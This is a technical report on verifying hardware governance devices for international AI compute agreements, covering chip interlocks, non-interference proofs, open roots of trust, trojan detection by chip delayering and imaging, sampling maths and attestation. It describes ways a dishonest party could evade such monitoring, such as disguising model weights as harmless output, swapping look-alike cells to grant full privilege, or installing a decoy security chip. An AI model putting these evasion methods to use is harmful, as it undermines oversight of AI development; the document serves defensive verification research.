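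### What the interlock can and cannot see

The interlock, which sits on the only path into the AI chip, helps keep that chip out of the trusted computing base. It can record what goes in and out while treating the chip as a black box, so designers can adapt it more easily to a new model or a different maker's chip.

Petrie and Aarne describe how interlocks could also control which chips work together. The owner declares which devices will exchange data. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its permitted partners, generates a new session key and sends it to them in encrypted form. The interlock encrypts everything that leaves the enclosure with that session key, so unlisted devices cannot read it. This process also gives the guarantee processors the layout of the whole cluster. They need it because one chip's share of a huge training run may look like ordinary arithmetic.

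An interlock closer to the chip can monitor more of the traffic but has to work faster. The table uses Petrie and Aarne's figures for Nvidia's H100. The third column gives their rough estimate of the computing power needed to encrypt all the traffic, as a share of the chip's.

| Position of the interlock | Approximate data rate | Cost of encryption | Traffic it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to the wider network | 128 gigabytes a second | 0.5% | Direct links between chips; traffic between each chip and its memory |
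| Direct links between chips | 900 gigabytes a second | 3% | Traffic between each chip and its memory |
| Connection between chip and memory | 3,000 gigabytes a second | 11% | Data that stays inside the chip |

Replacing the network card is the easiest of these to do from outside, since data-centre operators already fit cards from other makers. Baker and colleagues think the connections nearest the chip would be very difficult to tap, because they are proprietary and the chip and its memory share a package. Even at 100 gigabytes a second, a device that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to process the data immediately or keep only random samples.

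Interlocks don't monitor the computation itself, so a dishonest owner could program the chip to disguise trained model weights as harmless-looking output, or generate training data inside the cluster instead of bringing it in from outside. The chip's instructions might also do something other than what the manual describes, and a dishonest maker could understate the chip's speed, leaving spare capacity for unreported work. Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning a random sample of the instructions on chips that both sides have secured and checking whether the results match.

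The interlock also does not monitor routes that bypass it, such as radio emissions or changes in power consumption. It would not detect a trojan in the AI chip that occasionally corrupted a result, so A would still need other protection against sabotage.

### Stating what the device may reveal

A proof needs a precise statement to prove, and "has no backdoor" is too vague. For leaks, the standard starting point is a property called non-interference. Let *p* be the public input to a device, *s* the secret data it handles, and out(*p*, *s*) everything an outsider can observe. The device satisfies non-interference if, for every public input *p* and every pair of secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂,

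out(*p*, *s*₁) = out(*p*, *s*₂).

The equation means that changing the secret never changes anything an outsider can see. This rules out a backdoor that reveals even one bit of a key. Suppose the device sends out the first bit of the key whenever *p* equals a magic number. Two keys with different first bits would then produce different outputs for that value of *p*, so the equation would fail. Nobody has to guess the magic number, because the proof covers every *p*.

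A governance device can't satisfy this rule in full, because its report has to depend on A's secret workload. The parties can relax the rule by agreeing on a permitted answer *f*(*p*, *s*), such as "yes" or "no" to whether a training run stayed below a limit. They then require the outputs to be the same whenever *f*(*p*, *s*₁) = *f*(*p*, *s*₂), so two runs with different models but the same answer must produce identical reports. If the signature method uses a random number chosen by the device, a malicious device could hide data in that number. A method without this random choice avoids the problem.

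The check then depends on what the parties count as output. If they count only the text of the report, a device could pass and still leak a key by answering slightly later whenever a bit of the key is 1. To catch this, the model would also have to include the timing of each message.

Non-interference also doesn't guarantee that a report is true. A device that always reported "compliant" would satisfy it but be useless to B, who needs a proof that the recorded total equals the operations performed. A device that shut down every chip on a set date could satisfy it too, so A needs another property, for instance that the device passes data through unchanged unless a disclosed rule blocks it. Each side should write its own list of properties, because a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to specify.

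In *Security Verification of the OpenTitan Hardware Root of Trust*, Oberg, Rizzo and Kastner (2023) used a related method on OpenTitan. They listed the chip's sensitive assets and security requirements, then turned them into formal rules about where information may flow. Checking the design against those rules exposed weaknesses, which the designers fixed in the hardware. According to Rizzo and Oberg, in *Security verification of an open source hardware root of trust*, conventional tests of whether a circuit does its job can miss such weaknesses. The work used Radix, a commercial tool, so an outsider would need a licence to repeat it exactly.

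### From the source description to the layout

The most complete public proof for this kind of hardware concerns Ibex, the main processor core in OpenTitan, which the British non-profit company lowRISC maintains. The core's specification is a formal definition of the RISC-V instruction set, written in a language called Sail, that sets out exactly what each instruction should do. lowRISC's *Open Source Correctness Proof for Ibex* states that, given equivalent inputs, the core's source description and the specification will produce the same memory operations in the same order forever. Anyone can reproduce the proof with free software.

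The proof grew out of an earlier one by lowRISC and the universities of Oxford and Cambridge for CHERIoT-Ibex, a version of the core with extra memory protection. Business Weekly's *lowRISC C.I.C. powers-up influential technology toolbox* describes the earlier proof as covering any stream of instructions. In IoT Insider's *lowRISC announces formal verification for CHERIoT Ibex*, Peter Sewell of Cambridge said the work had shown that full formal verification of such designs was viable "with reasonable effort".

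lowRISC lists exceptions for the fetching of instructions, for behaviour that the standard leaves undefined and for the exact configuration of the core. It calls these relatively minor. That is reasonable for accidental bugs, which could be anywhere, but someone planting a backdoor could read the list and choose a place on it. The result also concerns the order of memory operations and not their timing, and it covers only the core. The encryption circuits, the key storage and the firmware would need proofs of their own.

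A proof about the source description also has to hold for the chip. Design software translates the description into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. Other software then arranges the gates and wires into a layout for the factory. Engineers check the netlist with a program that tries to prove that it computes the same functions as the description. They check the layout by extracting a circuit from it and comparing that circuit with the netlist. The next section covers how inspectors can compare manufactured chips with the layout.

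A faulty or malicious checking program could approve a bad translation, so it helps if A and B each run their own. Some proof-finding programs can also write out every step of a proof for a much shorter program to check, so the parties need to trust only the shorter program.

Baker and colleagues note that an honest repeat of the translation might not match the original, because design software can give a different result each time. They also cite Amazon's figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores working in parallel on a single modern design, though a small guarantee processor should need far fewer. They list matching a scanned layout to its source description as an open research problem.

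They also warn that A could install a perfect copy of an open-source security chip as a decoy, leaving it disconnected from the functions it should control. Every proof about the security chip would still hold, but none would apply to the AI chip. B therefore has to check the connections between the proven part and everything around it, and some of those connections may run through the AI chip's proprietary circuits.

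Other attacks use physical effects that these proofs leave out, because the proofs usually model a wire as carrying a 0 or a 1 rather than a voltage. An altered layout might include a small capacitor that gains a little charge every time a certain wire switches and changes a stored bit once it is full. The capacitor would not appear in the source description, so the comparison of layout and netlist has to look for analogue additions as well. A brief drop in voltage can also make a correct processor skip a security check. Dalrymple is much less sure that hardware can withstand physical and electromagnetic attacks than that software can be free of exploitable bugs.

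### OpenTitan and Caliptra in 2026

OpenTitan and Caliptra are roots of trust, components that hold a device's identity keys and check its firmware at start-up. Neither monitors AI workloads, so a guarantee processor would need much more. But they show how much companies are now willing to publish about a security chip.

In March 2026, Google announced that commercially available Chromebooks contained the first production OpenTitan chip, which was made by Nuvoton and followed seven years of development. Google expected to start using the chip in its own data centres later that year. The project publishes its source description, documentation and tests. It also lets a buyer take "ownership" of the chip and control when to update it. That would appeal to A, though in a governance device the other parties would want a say in updates too. OpenTitan's timeline lists a second design, Darjeeling,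 which the chip company Rivos sent for manufacture in October 2025.

A company cannot build the whole chip from the published files. According to lowRISC, a manufacturer also needs proprietary circuits for memory, power, sensors and the entropy source, along with its own software. The entropy source supplies the random numbers from which a device makes its keys, so it is an obvious place for a backdoor. A backdoored source could produce numbers that pass every statistical test but that its designer can predict. Publishing the rest of the chip would not reveal this. The parties could reduce the risk by combining random numbers from several independent sources, since one source without a backdoor would make the result unpredictable.

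Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, has also tested OpenTitan's physical defences in the laboratory, working with Google and lowRISC. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how the institute's engineers exposed the silicon, measured signals that might reveal keys, and used lasers and electromagnetic pulses to try to cause errors. The test programs are public, so other laboratories can repeat the measurements. The institute calls the security model robust but does not report what each attack achieved. It mentions the highest Common Criteria level, but this refers to the certification of the laboratory site, not the chip.

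Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded in 2022, publishes even more of its supporting evidence. Bryankel says that every release includes code, documentation, test programs and validation results, and that independent firms carry out formal verification. Microsoft also commissioned an outside review of version 0.9, published as NCC Group's *Caliptra Security Assessment* (2023). By August 2026, lowRISC, Google and Microsoft were extending the tests for version 2.2 to more of its encryption circuits and its processor core, according to a conference programme published that month by CHIPS Alliance (2026), the industry body that hosts the project.

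It is harder to tell which products contain Caliptra. The project's specification, published by CHIPS Alliance, calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server chips. This means the companies have committed to including it in planned products, which is weaker evidence than a chip on sale.

Outsiders can't always run a published test. CHIPS Alliance's *Open source and CI-driven RTL testing and verification for Caliptra’s RISC-V VeeR*, an undated article on Caliptra's processor core, explains that some of the tests could not yet run on open-source tools alone. Under the proposed arrangement, closed commercial tools would run on the project's behalf, and only results such as "pass" or a coverage figure would be published. A state without those tools would have to trust the results, whereas it could check the Ibex proof itself.

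### Firmware that outsiders can audit

Firmware may change many times during a device's life, and rereading all of it after each update would be slow. CHERIoT, a platform for small devices, makes the job easier by dividing the firmware into compartments. The hardware lets each compartment use only the memory and peripherals it has explicit permission to use. Building the firmware also produces an audit report that lists everything each compartment can reach.

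CHERIoT's *Why the alleged ESP32 backdoor couldn't happen here* uses a real example to show how this would work. The ESP32 is a small computer chip with a closed-source Bluetooth driver. Researchers found undocumented commands in the driver that could read and write the device's memory, and news reports called them a backdoor. CHERIoT's developers think the reports exaggerated the danger, since an attack probably requires physical access.

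On CHERIoT, the audit report for the network driver's compartment lists the network device, a small allowance of memory, some standard library functions and a few services for passing data on. It lists no general access to memory or to the stored firmware, so a malicious driver there couldn't overwrite the firmware, even if nobody had read the driver's code. The tools can also block the signing of any version whose permissions break an agreed rule.

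The same approach could work for a governance device's firmware. A would look for any compartment that could both read model weights and send data out, while B would check that only the counting compartment could change the total. After each update, they could start by checking the permissions that had changed.

But the report shows only what each compartment can access, and some compartments need dangerous permissions to work. The network compartment, for example, can still leak any unencrypted data that passes through it. The guarantee also depends on the processor enforcing the permissions correctly, which is why the CHERIoT-Ibex proof matters.

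### Help from AI

Formal verification takes a lot of skilled work. Baker and colleagues suggested in 2025 that progress in AI could make it cheaper and extend it to more complex designs, and Dalrymple made a similar forecast that year. There is still little public evidence that AI can do this for hardware. In a May 2026 press release, Caspia Technologies announced two AI-driven features for CODAx, its tool for finding security flaws in a chip's source description, and disclosed some results from an audit of Caliptra. This is weak evidence because Caspia sells the tool. A better test would be to hide trojans in several open designs and publish how many the tool found and missed, and how many false alarms it raised.

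AI is safest to use where its errors are easy to catch. If an AI system writes a proof, a small conventional program can check every step, so neither state has to trust the system that wrote it. There is nothing comparable to check when an AI system searches a design and reports no backdoor. People would also have to read any specification an AI system drafted, because a valid proof can still prove the wrong property.

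### How much openness matters

Some engineers think that advocates of open hardware overrate the value of publishing designs. In their view, security depends mainly on whether a design is simple enough to understand and whether competent people have examined it. A law could require makers to show their designs to outside experts who promise to keep them secret. Apple's closed operating systems have a better reputation for security than many open-source systems, partly because Apple is quick to remove old and complicated features.

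CHERIoT's developers recommend open code but warn that auditing somebody else's work is notoriously hard. They argue that hiding a flaw is much easier than finding one, and cite the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers competed to hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. They also note that when they wrote, 70 vulnerabilities had already been published that year in the Linux kernel, whose code anyone can read.

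Confidential review may well be enough within one country, but it has two weaknesses between rivals: a court in one country can't compel a maker in the other, and an expert bound to secrecy can't show other governments the circuit that caused concern. A secret proof has the same problem. Petrie and Aarne note that the security logic on some of the small processors inside Nvidia's chips appears to have been formally verified, but a Chinese official who can't see the proof or the design has little reason to trust it. If the design is published, each state can choose its own reviewers, use its own tools and check the same files again years later.

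The sceptics are right that publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone will review it. Google counts more than 275 contributors to OpenTitan, but contributors mostly build and test features, and few may have spent months looking for a planted flaw. The projects also arranged the best-known outside reviews themselves. Microsoft paid for NCC Group's assessment, and Google and lowRISC worked with Fraunhofer. A rival state would have good reason to send its own team, and an agreement could set aside time and money for each side to do so before anyone installed a device.

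The case for openness is weaker for the secure enclosure. Petrie and Aarne note that makers of tamper-resistant hardware commonly keep their methods secret, because attackers have a greater advantage against physical defences than against good cryptography. Publishing the location of every sensor could help A avoid them. The parties could instead publish the guarantee processor and its firmware in full and let each side's experts inspect the enclosure in confidence. B would then have less evidence to show anyone else that the enclosure works.

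## Checking manufactured chips against the design

A mathematical proof applies to a design, so it protects nobody if the factory makes a different chip. Even if A and B both accept the proofs for a guarantee processor, A needs evidence that the processors in its racks follow the proven layout, and B needs the same evidence about processors it may never have handled. The most direct check is to take chips apart and compare them with the layout. This destroys the chips, so inspectors can examine only a sample.

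### Taking a chip apart

A gives B a complete list of serial numbers, and B picks chips from it at random, because A could offer only clean chips if it made the choice. Inspectors should collect the chosen chips straight away, before A can replace them. A might also suspect B of picking chips that B had altered earlier so that it could accuse A. To prevent this, each state could seal a secret number in an envelope. They then open the envelopes, add the numbers and use the sum to generate the random picks. Neither state can control the result without knowing the other's number.

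Engineers first dissolve the chip's plastic package with strong acid. The silicon inside has transistors on its surface and layers of metal wiring above them. Small metal plugs called vias connect each wiring layer to the next. Baker and colleagues cite a figure of up to 100 layers for a modern chip. Engineers polish or etch the layers away one at a time and photograph each with a scanning electron microscope, which can show single transistors on even the newest chips. Each picture covers a tiny patch, so software stitches thousands of them into a map of the layer. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, where the wiring meets the transistors, cost 16 times as much as images of a wiring layer.

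Software then aligns the map with the layout. Most digital logic consists of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform one simple operation. The software reconstructs the circuit by identifying the cell at each position and tracing the wires between cells, then compares the result with the reference design. Chip companies already do this kind of work to investigate failures and support lawsuits over intellectual property.

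Finally, a person reviews the mismatches. Most are harmless, because dust, scratches and badly joined pictures can make a normal cell look wrong. The reviewer can photograph a doubtful spot again or look at the same spot on a second chip. But finding no problem on the second chip does not rule out tampering on the first, since someone may have altered only a few chips.

### A blind test on four generations of chips

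In 2023, Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and colleagues in Bochum, Germany, published a test of this method on real chips. They had the design files and finished chips for the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre generations of manufacturing, where smaller numbers mean smaller features. According to Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the team could not insert trojans into finished chips, so one member altered the design files. His colleagues then searched for differences between the chips and the files without knowing what or where they were.

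The team worked from the back of the chips and photographed only the lowest layers, which contain the standard cells. This is much less work than removing every layer, but it leaves the wiring above the cells unchecked. The inspected area of the chip in the team's press photograph was about two square millimetres. On a 28-nanometre chip, a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells.

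The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one in 3,000. That is manageable for a small security chip, but at the same rate a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms.

The researchers published their images, design data and software, which let another group re-examine them. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) applied a new method to the 24 changes in which one standard cell had replaced another. The method compared the positions of the vias, which appear as bright spots in the images. For each type of cell, it lined up 50 examples and kept only the spots that appeared in most of them, which removed most of the dust and noise. It then checked whether each cell on the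 chip fitted its supposed type better than any other.

| Generation | Swapped cells | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The new method found all 24. It raised many false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip because bright flecks in the images looked like vias. Even for the 28-nanometre chip, the analysis took only about a day of computing on a laptop and two to four hours of a person's time. Preparing and photographing the chips is more expensive.

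These results need some caution. The 2026 team developed its method on data that were already public, which is easier than a blind search. Each chip also had only six changes, so finding three is statistically compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent, and finding all six is compatible with a rate as low as 54 per cent. The changes were ordinary cell swaps, whereas a determined attacker would look for changes that the microscope shows poorly.

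### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues then looked for such changes. They compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions, and scored each pair by the share of vias that matched. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older generations and 0.5 for the 28-nanometre one. Five pairs at 28 nanometres had identical via patterns, as did one pair at 90 and one at 40.

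Most of the look-alikes were logical opposites. An inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, while a buffer passes its input on unchanged. At 28 nanometres, some inverters and buffers had the same pattern of vias, so the software could not detect a swap between them, even though it would reverse a signal. Sharper pictures of the same features would not help. The team expects the problem to get worse as features shrink, but it examined only one cell library (a factory's catalogue of standard cells) at each size. Leading AI chips are from much newer generations, which the industry labels 3 to 5 nanometres.

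To show what an attacker could do, the team used Ibex, the processor core for which lowRISC published a correctness proof. Two swaps in a 28-nanometre layout, or three in a 65-nanometre one, made the core treat every program as having the highest privilege level. Any program could then read secret keys or bypass the check on firmware. The team simulated these chips but did not manufacture them. An ordinary test would reveal this change as soon as a program attempted a forbidden operation and succeeded. Hiding the change behind a secret trigger would take many more swaps, which would give inspectors more to find.

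Designers can easily avoid this problem if they act early. Dorschel and colleagues redid their 28-nanometre design without the nine types of cell in the five identical pairs, which increased its area by 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. An attacker at the factory could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer look like the cell that should be there. Two states could ban such cells in the specification of a guarantee processor with almost no increase in area or power use.

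Neither method in the table would detect changes to dopants. Special electron-microscope techniques can show differences in doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that examining a whole chip this way would be expensive and difficult. Inspectors could use these techniques only on the most sensitive circuits, such as the random number source.

This favours making the guarantee processor with older chip technology. A small processor that adds up signed receipts could probably use 28-nanometre technology. A larger one that rechecked some of the AI chip's work would benefit from newer technology, but there would then be less evidence that inspectors could recognise an altered cell.

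### Looking without destroying

If inspecting a chip makes it unusable, the chips in use cannot have had that inspection. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Andrew Huang (2023) proposed a way to inspect a chip while it is still on its circuit board. Silicon blocks visible light but is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres. An ordinary digital camera can detect some of this light if its infrared filter is removed. If the back of the silicon is exposed, an inspector can shine infrared light through it and photograph the lowest layer of metal.

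The pictures are much coarser than an electron microscope's. They show details down to about one micron, a thousandth of a millimetre, whereas a small logic gate in a 28-nanometre chip is only about 0.8 microns tall. But the equipment is cheap and fast. *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a post on Huang's Bunnie Studios blog, describes an automatic version that photographs a whole chip in minutes. It has a reasonable chance of counting the gates on a 130-nanometre chip, and on a 22-nanometre chip it can limit undetected extra circuitry to a couple of dozen flip-flops, the small circuits that each store one bit.

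Huang's *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (Bunnie Studios, 2026) shows that memory is easier to check. A designer could add a few kilobytes of hidden memory that responds only to a secret sequence of inputs, without noticeably changing the chip's size or power consumption. In a governance device, this memory could hold stolen data or a second version of the firmware. But even a small block of memory needs supporting circuits that show clearly in infrared images, so an inspector can count the blocks and compare them with the published design. Huang concludes that someone with special access to the factory might still hide a few dozen bytes by adding a row to an existing block. That is too little for a program but enough for a secret key, which usually takes 16 or 32 bytes.

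Huang wants to combine infrared images with scan tests, which factories already use to find manufacturing defects. A scan test loads a pattern of bits into the chip's flip-flops, lets the logic run and reads out the result. A malicious chip could detect the test and give the right answers while it runs, but this would require extra circuitry, which should be large enough to appear in the image if the test is complicated enough. Huang has not yet proved how much circuitry such a chip would need. He expects the newest generations of chips to need more elaborate tests, because hundreds of gates could go unnoticed in them.

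Ordinary X-ray machines show the size of a chip's silicon and its connecting wires, but not its transistors. X-ray ptychography can map the transistors and wiring in three dimensions without damaging the chip. It needs a synchrotron, a building-sized particle accelerator, and few exist. Huang gives a scanning speed of about three hours for 20 cubic microns. At that rate, a square millimetre of circuitry ten microns deep would take about 170 years, and a machine a thousand times faster would still take two months. The owner would also have to send the chip to the synchrotron and back, and couriers could tamper with it on the way.

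Inspectors can also check a chip by measuring its power consumption or how quickly signals pass through it. They give the same inputs to many chips and compare the measurements with those from known-good ones. Extra circuitry draws a little power and can slow nearby signals, but normal variation between chips hides small changes. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, such measurements can typically detect a trojan only if it makes up at least a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of the design. For a block the size of Caliptra, with 1.6 million gates, that means about 160 to 1,600 gates. For an AI chip with 50 billion transistors, it means 5 to 50 million transistors. Caliptra has several million, so even a trojan as large as that whole block might escape notice. That detection limit dates from 2015, and better instruments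 may have lowered it.

| Method | Smallest thing it can show | Speed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope | Single transistors | Slow, with much skilled preparation | Permission to destroy the chip |
| X-ray ptychography | Single transistors | Hours for a tiny volume | Delivery of the chip to a synchrotron |
| Infrared camera | About one micron | Minutes for a whole chip | An exposed and preferably polished back |
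| Power and timing measurements | Changes of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the circuit | Fast | Electrical contact and known-good chips |

A flexHEG's guarantee processor is easier to check before assembly, because the finished device's enclosure covers the back of the chip, and opening it might make the device erase its keys. Inspectors could take infrared images and electrical measurements of every guarantee processor just before assembly. They could then open a random sample of finished devices, together with any processor whose image looked odd.

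### How many chips to open

The sampling formula given earlier assumed that inspectors recognise every altered device. A more general one allows for mistakes. Let *f* be the share of chips that someone has altered, and *d* the chance that inspectors notice the change when they examine an altered chip. One randomly chosen chip then reveals the cheating with probability *fd*, because the chip must be altered and the inspectors must notice. It fails to do so with probability 1 − *fd*. If the results are independent, all *n* chips in a sample fail with probability (1 − *fd*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one altered chip is therefore

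1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*.

To be 95 per cent sure of catching one, inspectors need the smallest *n* for which (1 − *fd*)^*n* is at most 0.05, or about 3/(*fd*).

| Share of chips altered | Sample if *d* = 1 | Sample if *d* = 0.9 | Sample if *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 32 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 332 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,328 | 5,990 |

These numbers hardly depend on how many chips A owns. A sample of 299 works as well for a million chips as for 50,000. The formula slightly overestimates the sample needed when the sample is a large part of the stock. If A has 1,000 chips and has altered ten, about 260 are enough.

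The number of chips B needs to open depends on how many A would have to alter. Suppose A owns 100,000 governed chips and wants to hide a training run as big as Meta's Llama 3 run, which used 16,000. A would have to alter 16 per cent of its chips, so B would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 18. If B is worried about ten altered devices in a million, it would need to open about 259,000 for the same chance. Destructive sampling is therefore a strong check on large-scale evasion but nearly useless against the theft of a single model through a single device.

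The cost depends on what the inspectors have to destroy. If an AI chip costs $30,000, a sample of 299 costs about $9 million before any laboratory work. If the guarantee processor is a separate chip costing $50, a sample of the same size costs about $15,000. The saving is much smaller when the processor comes from a finished flexHEG, because the inspectors may have to break the enclosure and lose the AI chip as well.

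Human review also takes time. At 91 per chip, as in the 2026 analysis of the 28-nanometre images, 299 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms. One person would need about 450 hours to review them at a minute each.

The formula also assumes that inspectors miss changes by chance. If a speck of dust hides an altered cell on one chip, dust probably won't hide it on the next altered chip, so a larger sample helps. But if the altered cell looks identical to the original, *d* is zero for every chip and no sample is large enough, so the ban on look-alike cells can do more for B than thousands of extra inspections.

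Checking a sample of chips against the reference design catches substitution, but it cannot reveal a backdoor in the design itself, because every chip would still match. The parties have to rely on open review and proof to find that kind of backdoor.

### Samples from the factory and from the racks

Sampling chips at the factory cannot detect tampering or substitution that happens after they leave. Suppose 100,000 chips leave the factory without defects, and A replaces 1,000 of them during repairs over the next two years. Inspectors would find no substitutes at the factory, however many chips they opened there. If they instead drew 299 chips from the racks after those two years, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one substitute, assuming *d* = 1.

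B therefore has to sample installed chips, as well as spares and chips awaiting repair. It should sample each data hall separately if it suspects that A would put altered chips in one place. If all 1,000 substitutes were in a hall of 5,000 chips, they would make up 20 per cent of that hall, and sampling 14 chips there would probably be enough. B would also have to return periodically, because A could substitute chips the day after an inspection. Seals on the installed devices would let B return less often.

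Factory samples are still worth taking. They catch problems before anyone installs the chips, and they help establish who is responsible. If chips are clean at the factory but turn out to be altered once in the racks, suspicion falls on shippers, technicians or the owner.

A has an easier task than B because it possesses the devices it is worried about. It can open as many as it can afford in its own laboratory, without asking permission. It should still sample at random from all its deliveries, because B might have altered only the devices meant for a particular building.

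### Making inspection faster

Removing 100 layers one after another may take a laboratory too long for its findings to be useful. Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to work in parallel. Inspectors could use a separate copy of the chip for each layer, remove material down to a different depth in each copy, and photograph all the layers at once. They could also examine several sampled chips at the same time, or divide a single layer among many electron beams. Machines that write the masks for chip factories already use about 260,000 beams each, although they were not built for inspection.

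Inspecting each layer on a separate copy of the chip is less likely to catch a change that only some chips carry. If the change affects only one of 100 layers, an inspector who examines one layer of an altered chip has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the right one. That reduces *d* to 0.01 and raises the sample needed for *f* = 1 per cent from 299 to about 30,000. The method works well for finding a change that affects every chip, or for making a first complete map to compare with the layout. To find rare substitutes, inspectors should examine all the relevant layers of each chip.

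Baker and colleagues also suggest scanning only certain parts of the chip, such as the security module. This would save the most time on a large AI chip, where the module might take up a tiny fraction of the area. The inspectors would also have to scan the module's connections to the rest of the chip, in case the module was a decoy.

Inspectors could also use the same scans to check an AI chip's stated speed, by counting its arithmetic circuits to find how many operations it can perform per clock cycle. They could use them to read the permanent memory that holds the first firmware a device loads. That firmware reports on itself at start-up, so a malicious version could falsely report that it is genuine. Baker and colleagues regard the combination of delayering, scanning and circuit checking as technically ambitious, and nobody has publicly demonstrated it on a large sample of AI chips.

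### Inspecting the factory

Random sampling depends on a complete list of chips. If A can obtain unlisted chips, B could open every listed chip and still miss the altered ones. Inspectors at the factory can help by counting the chips it produces.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes two possible starting points for tracking AI chips. Inspectors would either count chips at the fabrication plants or check owners' declarations at data centres, then monitor the chips with cameras or on-chip devices. Scher and Thiergart think the supply chain is narrow enough to make monitoring practical, but they expect governments to resist giving the necessary access. They also propose interviews and whistleblower protection, which could test claims about how a factory makes its chips as well as how many it makes. More broadly, they argue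 that physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready.

Counting chips does not show whether the factory altered them. Dorschel and colleagues warn that one person with access to the layout files could swap cells without the rest of the factory noticing, because normal production would then build the altered design. They recommend digitally signing the files, strictly limiting who can open them and recording every change. Inspectors could compare the file used to make the masks with the one both states had approved, and do so again whenever the factory ordered new masks. They could also choose wafers at random before anyone at the factory knew which customer each wafer was for.

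Designers can also make trojans harder to insert, for example by filling unused space in the layout. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 designers in four teams tried to protect 7-nanometre layouts from three expert attackers. Even the best layouts had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit, which suggests that careful layout cannot replace inspection. The contest took place entirely before manufacture, so it does not show whether a microscope would have found the trojans.

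A state that hosts the factory would have the most opportunity to deceive inspectors, because it controls the building and can pressure the staff. Independent samples from the racks are therefore a useful check on the host. The laboratory that examines them should be in another country, or both states should work there together.

### Protecting trade secrets

A full set of layer images is close to a blueprint. A rival could use it to copy the chip, find accidental flaws to attack or learn where the tamper sensors are. The images could also reveal details of the factory's cell library and manufacturing process, as well as circuit blocks that other companies may own. Inspectors inside the factory might also see its settings and its other customers' products.

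The best way to protect secrets during an inspection is to keep few of them in the part that needs inspecting. If the states have already published the design of a separate guarantee processor, images of its logic reveal little. If the processor shares a die with the AI chip, inspectors can limit the scan to the agreed area and polish or cover the rest under the owner's supervision. Devices should also erase their signing keys before leaving the racks, so that the laboratory cannot recover the keys.

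For circuits that must stay secret, both states could supervise a laboratory whose computers have no outside connection. Software there would compare the images with the layout, and only the list of unexplained mismatches would leave the room. The factory's cell library could also stay partly secret. Puschner's team published its layouts in an anonymised form that did not identify the libraries, and Dorschel and colleagues still found the swaps by working out from the images what each type of cell looked like.

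Some loss of secrecy may be tolerable. Baker and colleagues point to reports that thieves have already taken much of the intellectual property in leading AI chips, so a controlled disclosure would do less harm than if the designs were still secret. They also think greater confidence in a chip's security could partly make up for its maker's loss of secrecy. A company that has kept its designs secret would probably disagree that the loss is tolerable.

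Secrecy also makes the results harder to check. The second Bochum analysis was possible only because the first team had released its images. It corrected the view that better microscopes might solve the problem. If a laboratory destroys its images after each inspection, nobody can repeat the comparison with better software or test a disputed finding. The states could instead lock the image files in storage that opens only with keys from both sides, and agree in advance that either may call for a second analysis.

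## What a device can prove about itself in operation

Opening sampled chips can show that their circuits match the agreed layout, but not what firmware the remaining devices are running. Party A could load altered firmware after an inspection and restore the agreed version before the next one. Party B therefore needs evidence from the working devices, and attestation, a device's signed statement of its identity and loaded software, can provide some of it.

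### One attestation, step by step

Suppose B wants to check a guarantee processor in A's data centre. The check relies on a secret key that the factory places in the chip. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the chip's signatures but cannot produce them. The maker signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip.

When the processor starts up, a small program in its permanent memory runs first. Before handing over to the next piece of software, it calculates a hash of that software. A hash is a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes long, that changes if even one bit of the software changes. The second piece of software then hashes the third before starting it, and so on. The chip combines the results in a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite. If *m* is the register's present value, *s* the next piece of software and *H* the hash function,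 then

new *m* = *H*(*m*, *H*(*s*)).

The final value depends on every piece of software the chip loaded and on the order in which it loaded them. If A loads an altered counting program, the register holds a different value before that program starts. The program cannot then set the register to the value the agreed version would have given, because nobody knows a practical way to find an input that makes a modern hash function produce a chosen result.

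B now sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The processor signs a report containing that number, the register's value and the versions of its firmware. The random number stops A from reusing a report that it saved before it changed the software. B checks the signature and the certificate, confirms that the report contains the number B sent, and compares the register's value with the one it expects for the agreed software.

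If everything matches, B knows that someone with a certified key signed the expected value after B sent the challenge. To conclude that the processor in A's building has loaded harmless software, B must also assume that the key is secret, the measuring circuit reports accurately, the maker's certificates are trustworthy and the expected value corresponds to harmless software.

### How each assumption could fail

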